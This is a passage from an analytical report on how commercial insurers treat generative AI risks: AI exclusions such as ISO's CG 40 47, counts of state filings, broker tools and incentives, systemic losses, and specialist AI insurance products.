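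The company then marks each entry as affirmed, silent or excluded. Part of the furniture seller's list might look like this if its CGL policy had ISO's CG 40 47, its D&O policy had Berkley's absolute exclusion, and its employment practices policy had an endorsement expressly covering AI hiring tools.

| Use of AI | Possible loss | Policy | AI cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot writes assembly guides | A bed collapses and injures a customer | CGL | Excluded |
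| Chatbot answers questions about refunds | Customers lose money on a wrong answer | E&O | Silent |
| Software ranks job applicants | A rejected applicant alleges discrimination | Employment practices | Affirmed |
| Company tells investors what AI has saved | Investors say it exaggerated | D&O | Excluded |
| Fraudsters imitate an executive's voice | An employee sends them money | Crime | Silent |

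The policies marked "silent" may still pay. Coverage for the voice fraud may depend largely on whether the crime policy includes payments that an employee was tricked into making willingly.

The next step is to negotiate, ideally before renewal, while the company can still approach other insurers. Lloyd's required its whole market to clarify cyber cover, but no one has required this for AI, so brokers may have to negotiate changes one insurer at a time, according to Insurance Business' *The cyber market is still working out AI coverage*.

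The exceptions that Jones Day proposes, for incidental use, bodily injury and ordinary negligence, would restore very different amounts of cover. An incidental-use exception might say that the exclusion does not apply where AI only summarized, translated or edited a document. That wording would probably preserve the company's cover in the factory case, where the AI summary omitted a loose machine guard. An exception for bodily injury would restore much more. It would leave CG 40 47 excluding only property damage and the Coverage B offenses, and an insurer willing to agree to that might offer the narrower CG 40 48 instead. Insurers are likely to resist an exception for ordinary negligence most, because negligence is the usual allegation in a liability suit and little of the exclusion would be left. A company with limited bargaining power would probably do best to ask for the incidental-use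 exception, with examples written into the clause to prevent disputes over what "incidental" means.

The last step is to document governance, which for Aon includes model tests, supplier checks and a named person in charge of AI. Aon says companies that can show all this will get "cleaner terms" and more cover. D&O insurers also want to know how a company checks its public statements about AI. These records have to be accurate. If a company tells its insurer that an employee approves every chatbot answer when nobody does, the insurer may be able to contest a claim because the application was false.

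### Aon's two tools

On July 27, 2026, Aon launched an AI Risk Diagnostic, a two-part assessment based on information the client supplies (Aon, 2026). One part rates how mature the client's AI governance and controls are, and the other identifies where AI creates new risks or worsens old ones. The client receives an overall assessment, charts of its exposures and a ranked list of recommendations. Aon based the diagnostic on frameworks including the EU's AI Act and the risk guidelines of the US standards agency NIST.

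Companies without documented AI governance now face refusals of cover at renewal, according to research by Willis, the broking business of WTW, cited in *Aon's AI diagnostic targets the governance gap insurers are watching* (Rosanes, 2026). Aon's diagnostic should help with the first and last steps of a coverage review, listing AI uses and documenting governance. But the results Aon describes don't include a review of the client's insurance policies, so a company could score well and still have an absolute AI exclusion on its E&O policy.

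Contract AI, which Aon launched in June 2026, uses AI to find exclusions of every kind, not only AI exclusions, and other limits on cover in reinsurance contracts. It searches three years of Aon's American and Canadian contracts across 15 kinds of business, according to *Aon's new AI platform to help insurers rapidly assess exclusions* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026). The same search used to take days or weeks by hand. Only Aon's reinsurance brokers use the tool, on behalf of insurers.

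AI exclusions in reinsurance could affect ordinary businesses indirectly. If reinsurers start excluding AI, an insurer that keeps covering it will bear those losses alone, so it will have a strong reason to add its own exclusion. Aon's brokers could spot the change in reinsurance contracts before it reached most companies' policies.

### Other brokers' advice

Marsh has opposed broad exclusions more openly than Aon does in its 2026 guide. Marsh's chief executive, Doyle, said such exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini. Studer, also of Marsh, wants insurers to keep covering AI where it only changes an existing risk, and to adapt their products where it exposes gaps. Studer was not certain that any risk is unique to AI. If none is, the case for separate AI policies looks weaker, and the best outcome for most companies would be ordinary policies that keep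 covering AI-related losses.

WTW has focused more on governance. A Willis report found insurers and brokers dividing into those that still rely on silent wording and those that offer affirmative cover with stricter conditions, according to Insurance Business' *AI adoption is outpacing governance frameworks, Willis warns*. Gallagher has concentrated on liability. *When AI gets it wrong, the company holds the bag* (Urosevic, 2026) quotes Paige Cheasley, who leads Gallagher's national technology practice, on who answers for an AI system's bad decision: "it would be the company that would have to own this". Gallagher also warns that reliance on a few model providers makes systemic losses more likely, which is close to Kalinich's view.

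### Aon's interests and its consistency

All these firms profit from the problem they describe. Brokers earn commissions or fees for placing insurance, and many also charge for advice. In a note on its Chicago panel, Aon called it "imperative" to have a broker who reviews AI cover continuously, and told readers to contact their Aon broker. Insurance Journal's *Aon Quarterly Profit Jumps on Commercial Risk Management Strength* (2026) shows that Aon's wider business is doing well, though it does not attribute the profit to AI. Aon calls its diagnostic "independent", but a company that uses it and finds a large AI risk may well buy more insurance through Aon.

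This doesn't make the advice wrong. Fenwick and Jones Day recommend much the same, although they too sell services to policyholders. Aon's interest is a stronger reason to doubt its judgment about how much coverage a company needs to buy than to doubt its warning to read endorsements carefully, which a client can check against its own policy.

Aon's statements about exclusions are mostly consistent. Kalinich said in July 2025 that "some" insurers were adding them, and the 2026 guide says that insurers use them selectively. The guide's claim that there are no broad exclusions needs some qualification because Berkley's form is about as broad as an exclusion can be. According to Rosanes, Willis also found that professional liability insurers moved toward either "affirmative warranties" or absolute exclusions between January 2025 and January 2026. Willis was describing one kind of insurance,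 so Aon may still be right about the market as a whole.

The guide is harder to reconcile with *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026), a report that three Aon employees, including Kalinich, helped to write. Several of its more than thirty authors are from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures AI agents. The report describes present cover for agents as "not fit for purpose" and says that agents are becoming harder to insure. It suggests that governments might have to share the losses from the most extreme risks. Kalinich had not asked the Senate for this a year earlier. A co-author need not agree with every sentence, and the report deals with agents, whereas the guide covers AI in general. Even so, a client who read only the guide would be much less worried than one who read the report.

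The guide's largest omission is that its insurance advice does not mention the linked claims that Kalinich said the industry could not absorb. It does mention the danger of relying on a few AI providers, and advises companies to include them in their continuity plans. Aon was still concerned about linked losses in November 2026, when it warned that failures at major technology providers could expose insurers to systemic losses (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). A client should therefore ask whether its policy excludes "widespread" events, as Chubb's AI cover does. With such an exclusion, a company could have express AI cover and still collect nothing if its provider's model failed for all its customers at once.

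## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Aon tells clients that insurers are using AI exclusions selectively. But George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that insures companies against generative AI losses, predicted in 2025 that 95 percent of insurers would "immediately employ" ISO's exclusions, according to Independent Agent. If he was right, most American businesses have lost some cover since January 2026.

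### Are exclusions reaching policies?

By July 31, 2026, insurers had filed generative AI exclusions in every American state except Minnesota. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, an insurance agency and marketplace, searched regulators' databases and found 4,078 "state-level records" of these exclusions, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Monthly filings behind the records peaked at 413 in February. Nearly all the records (3,955) concerned policies that contractors and small businesses commonly buy, such as CGL, E&O and umbrella policies, the last of which pay when a claim exceeds the limit of the policy beneath them.

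Trades Coverage used SERFF, the system through which insurers file policy wordings with most state regulators, and Florida's database, I-File. Both hold filings from "admitted" insurers, which a state licenses and supervises closely. The count leaves out non-admitted insurers, which take on unusual risks and have more freedom over their wording, so the true number of exclusions is probably higher.

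But the number of records doesn't show how many policies contain the exclusions. Rosanes does not define "record", though "state-level" suggests that one insurer could generate many. If each form counts once in each state, an insurer that files CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 in 40 states creates 80 records before it has attached either form to a policy.

A few large insurers also made most of the generative AI exclusion filings. Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, analyzed more than 40,000 forms submitted between January 1 and April 21, 2026. Seven insurers made over 60 percent of the exclusion filings, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28 percent, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* from the Big “I”, the American association of independent insurance agents. Regulators rejected fewer than 1 percent.

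About 40 percent of those exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, where a buyer could easily overlook them. Suppose the furniture seller has a $1 million CGL policy with no AI exclusion and a $5 million umbrella policy with one. A customer injured by following the chatbot's faulty assembly guide wins $3 million. The CGL insurer pays the first $1 million, the umbrella insurer refuses to pay the rest, and the seller owes $2 million. The exclusion would not have come up in a claim of $1 million or less.

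There is less evidence about how often insurers use the exclusions, and most of it goes against Lewin-Smith. In June 2026 Insurance Insider's market sources said they did not often see American insurers using the exclusions they had filed. The liability insurance market was "soft", meaning insurers were competing hard for business and had little wish to offer less cover than their rivals. A month later Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

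Statements from later in the year are similar. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers were still silent on AI, and in November Gallagher said the same of most policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI, was more pessimistic that month. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes her as saying that companies had lost protection "unbeknownst to them". But she also warned that a filed exclusion is not necessarily in use. This weakens her claim about lost protection, because the article's only figures on the spread of exclusions are counts of filings.

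Aon's account therefore looks more accurate for 2026. That may change when the soft market ends, because insurers that want to cut back coverage will already have approved exclusion wording. A large broker could settle the question by counting how many of its clients' renewals in 2026 and 2027 came with an AI exclusion, with a separate count for each kind of policy, including umbrella policies.

### Can insurers separate AI from everything else?

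AI is spreading through ordinary work so quickly that any boundary around its use is hard to draw. The software company ServiceTitan surveyed more than 1,000 leaders of contracting businesses in 2026, and 38 percent said AI was having a measurable effect on their business, up from 17 percent a year earlier. Rosanes reports that they used it most for estimating costs and managing bids. Matt Levin, head of research at Trades Coverage, warns that a contractor who used AI for a single estimate could have a later claim excluded.

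That could happen, but a CGL policy mainly insures injury and damage, which cost estimates rarely cause. Gallagher gives a more worrying example, in which AI helps to prepare a shop drawing, the detailed plan from which a workshop makes a part. The drawing contains an error, an employee approves it anyway, and the structure fails. The insurer may argue that the loss arose out of generative AI despite the employee's review. Gallagher adds that many project owners require contractors to carry a standard CGL policy and assume that it covers injury and damage broadly. A contractor with the AI endorsement could appear to meet the requirement but lack the cover the owner expects.

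Some people in the market worry instead that the exclusions are too narrow. A senior British underwriter told Insurance Insider that the American forms address chatbots and generative AI but don't deal effectively with AI agents, the fastest-growing use of AI in 2026. Suppose the furniture seller's AI purchasing agent, working without supervision, orders weaker bolts to save money, and a bed collapses and injures someone. The seller could argue that the injury came from a purchase, not from anything the AI wrote.

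The insurer probably has the better argument under ISO's wording. The exclusion does not require the AI's content to cause the harm, and most current agents run on language models, which fit ISO's definition of generative AI. An agent built on other technology might fall outside the exclusion. According to Big “I”, some insurers have removed this doubt by naming autonomous agents in their own definitions. The definition in Berkley's form already includes systems that generate "decisions".

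So insurers can probably write an exclusion that includes agents, but keeping everything else out of it is harder. Big "I" also reports that the definitions in the filings do not distinguish a company's own AI tools from services it buys. Tristan Fletcher of the AI company ChAI told Insurance Insider that AI is often too deeply embedded to carve out.

A division based on who misused the AI would be cleaner. John Farley, who runs Gallagher's cyber liability practice, distinguishes criminals who use AI as a weapon from AI that does not work as intended, and says cyber insurers generally affirm cover for the first. This cover is easier to affirm because the handler of a deepfake fraud claim need only establish that a criminal deceived somebody. The shop drawing, the bolts and nearly everything else in dispute fall into Farley's second category.

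Insurers could also change what the claims handler has to decide. Insuraviews' presenters expect some future exclusions to restore cover for AI that the policyholder has disclosed and can audit. The handler would then check whether the tool was on the company's list, which is simpler than working out how much it contributed to a loss. But the company would not be covered for AI losses when an employee had used a tool that nobody had declared.

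No court has yet issued a leading decision, and Lyons expects the new wordings to produce a generation of disputes over what they exclude. The most useful ruling would involve a case like the shop drawing, where AI and a human both contributed to an injury. A ruling on a chatbot that defamed someone without human involvement would give little guidance on the harder claims. Insurance law varies by state, so insurers and buyers would need appeal rulings from several states before they could rely on the answer.

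### Will losses arrive together or build up slowly?

The NotPetya cyberattack struck companies in dozens of countries at about the same time, and insurers could not ignore it. Insurance Insider's sources expect AI losses to appear gradually instead, as a rising number of claims under general liability, E&O and D&O policies. Liability claims can take years to emerge, so many from 2024 and 2025 may not have appeared yet. Insurers are already paying more than they expected on policies from 2022 to 2025, partly because outside investors are funding lawsuits, and AI claims would add to those costs.

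Farley worries more about a sudden shared failure. If a developer had to withdraw a major AI model to retrain it, thousands of businesses that depend on it could lose income at once. He compares this to the cloud outages of 2025, when customers could do nothing "except wait for them to come back up". Such an outage would cause a systemic loss, but mostly under policies that cover a company's own lost income. It would produce fewer of the injury and bad-advice claims that the ISO and Berkley exclusions target.

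A shared failure can also produce claims slowly. Suppose an update causes a popular model to overstate the weight that a common shelf bracket can hold, and 500 retailers' chatbots repeat the mistake. Over three years, shelves fall on customers of different companies in different states. Each insurer sees a few accidents that look unrelated, although they all have one cause. Asbestos claims also had a common cause and took decades to arrive. Gradual claims are therefore weak evidence that AI losses are independent. The insurer still faces the accumulation problem, but has more time to raise prices.

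The lawsuit figures cannot settle this. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) cites a study that Gallagher Re produced with MIT and Testudo, which counted more than 700 American generative AI lawsuits between 2020 and 2025. Intelligent Insurer's *US GenAI lawsuits surge nearly 1000% from 2012 to 2025* (2026) reports that filings rose 59 percent in 2024 and 137 percent in 2025. (The "2012" appears to be a slip for 2021.) If those rates refer to new suits each year, roughly half of the 700 date from 2025 alone, and the widely quoted 978 percent increase is a rise from a very small base, from about 30 suits a year to about 350. Yearly totals also don't show whether several suits came from the same fault in the same model.

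Kenneally studied incidents rather than lawsuits, classifying 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026, according to Hinton. A small cluster involved deaths, possible consequences for national security, or correlated failures across many policyholders, and Kenneally thinks ordinary insurance would struggle to absorb those. In 329 of the 357 cases, standard cybersecurity measures such as software patches would not have helped, so a cyber insurer's usual security questions would be a poor guide to most of these losses. Public databases tend to include dramatic incidents and miss quiet ones, so her proportions may not match what insurers will see.

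Gallagher also surveyed insurance professionals about losses their clients had suffered, and a fifth knew of some. Of those who did, just over half said insurance had covered the losses in full, 44 percent in part, and 3 percent not at all. This is consistent with Marsh's view that claims are few, because a broker with thousands of clients needs only one AI claim to answer yes.

The survey is the most direct evidence here that silent policies pay. It probably overstates how often they do, since a company that thinks it has no cover may never report a loss to its insurer or broker. "In part" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the insurer disputed half the claim, or only that the client paid an ordinary deductible.

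The same professionals expected AI losses in many kinds of insurance. Gallagher's *Classes of business insurance professionals expect to see losses* lists cyber first at 33 percent, followed by product liability at 30 percent and employment practices at 23 percent. General liability and auto together got 19 percent. Business interruption, which would bear much of the loss from Farley's outage, got only 7 percent. These are expectations, but they fit the gradual account better than the sudden one.

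Insurers could find out which account is right by recording the model and version involved in every AI claim, under every kind of policy, and pooling the results. Claims that clustered around particular updates would show accumulation even if they were made years apart. Several years with few claims would prove much less, because a rare shared failure might not have happened yet. Gallagher says some insurers and reinsurers are already developing ways to track how far their clients depend on the dominant AI platforms.

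### Can companies buy the cover back?

When ISO excluded cyber losses from its CGL form, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage found no admitted standalone policy that would restore the coverage contractors lose to the AI exclusions. Specialist products exist, but each suits only certain customers.

Munich Re has insured AI since 2018. Its aiSure product covers unexpected errors in a model's performance, and the company describes it as suited to frequent, small losses. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports that Mosaic began using aiSure in February 2026 to offer AI developers and vendors up to €15 million of cover. The policy pays when a model misses an accuracy target agreed in advance, according to The Royal Gazette, which interviewed Mosaic's Dennis Bertram. This avoids the problem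 in Bertram's earlier complaint about black boxes, because the insurer has to measure how often the model is wrong but doesn't have to understand why.

The target also limits what other insurance the policy can replace. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its inspection software will catch 98 percent of defective parts. If it catches only 95 percent, the policy should pay for the vendor's losses under the guarantee. If it catches 99 percent and one of the parts it missed injures somebody, the policy does not pay because the software met its target, though an ordinary liability policy without an AI exclusion might.

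Testudo's policy comes closer to reversing CG 40 47. It covers liability for injuries, property damage and defamation caused by AI output, as well as customers' financial losses, copyright claims and accidental disclosure of data, according to Independent Agent. Testudo sells it to companies that use other firms' generative AI, not to developers or vendors of AI products, so the furniture seller could apply. Lewin-Smith told S&P Global that Testudo could quote a price within an hour from general facts about the client's business, the model's provider and how the client uses the model. That is convenient for buyers, but a price set so quickly must rely heavily on Testudo's analysis of lawsuits and is subject to the limits of that data.

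Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the insurers' research body the Geneva Association, describe several other products from a list that an Aon employee helped to compile. Armilla, an agency that writes policies on behalf of Lloyd's syndicates, covers legal costs and damages when a model underperforms, including through hallucinations. AXA XL's endorsement extends a cyber policy to generative AI. It covers contaminated training data, failure to obtain rights to use data, and liability under the EU's AI Act. But it applies mainly to companies that develop and deploy their own models, and may not help a business that only uses ChatGPT, such as the furniture seller.

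Eligible companies may still not find enough cover. Kenneally says specialist policies are usually narrow and their limits can be low for the risk. Ropes & Gray note that specialty insurers, particularly at Lloyd's, often decline to cover any language model risks. If the furniture seller had AI exclusions on both its $1 million CGL policy and its $5 million umbrella, a specialist policy with a $1 million limit would replace at most a sixth of the lost cover.

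In February 2025 the Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions, 100 in each of China, France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. More than 90 percent wanted cover for generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. Jia and colleagues call this willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advise caution. The survey included only people whose organizations already used generative AI and had recently bought insurance, and their answers didn't commit them to spending any money. Companies that had suffered severe AI failures were also keener to buy, which would worry insurers because a policy that attracts mainly high-risk customers has to cost more.

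Over 60 percent of surveyed businesses with more than 50 employees believed that they already had insurance for generative AI risks. Many may have been right in early 2025, when Verisk had not yet announced its exclusions and a policy that was silent on AI could pay. Businesses that still believe this could face uninsured losses if their policies were renewed with an exclusion they didn't notice.

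British companies may need replacement cover less. In June 2026 Insurance Insider reported that the London market had not followed American insurers in filing exclusions. David Powell of the Lloyd's Market Association said the association was waiting for insurers to ask for AI wording. He saw "a growing appetite" for spelling out what policies cover. By October, Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported that some British insurers were moving to affirmative wording across major kinds of business insurance, while American insurers still focused on exclusions.

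The contrast between American and British insurers is real but easy to overstate. American insurers file their exclusions with regulators, where anyone can count them, whereas British insurers do not need approval for commercial wordings. Affirmative wording also does not always add cover, as the reviewed-answers endorsement for the airline's chatbot showed. No market-wide rule governs AI wording, as Insurance Business noted, so a British insurer can stay silent or change its position.

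A broker could test whether replacement cover is available in practice by asking the specialist insurers to quote for a business whose CGL policy has CG 40 47 attached. The quotes would be for the cover the exclusion removed, at the same limit. If several insurers offered an affordable premium, the exclusion would have done little more than move the risk to another policy, as happened with cyber. If none would quote, the business would be carrying the risk itself.
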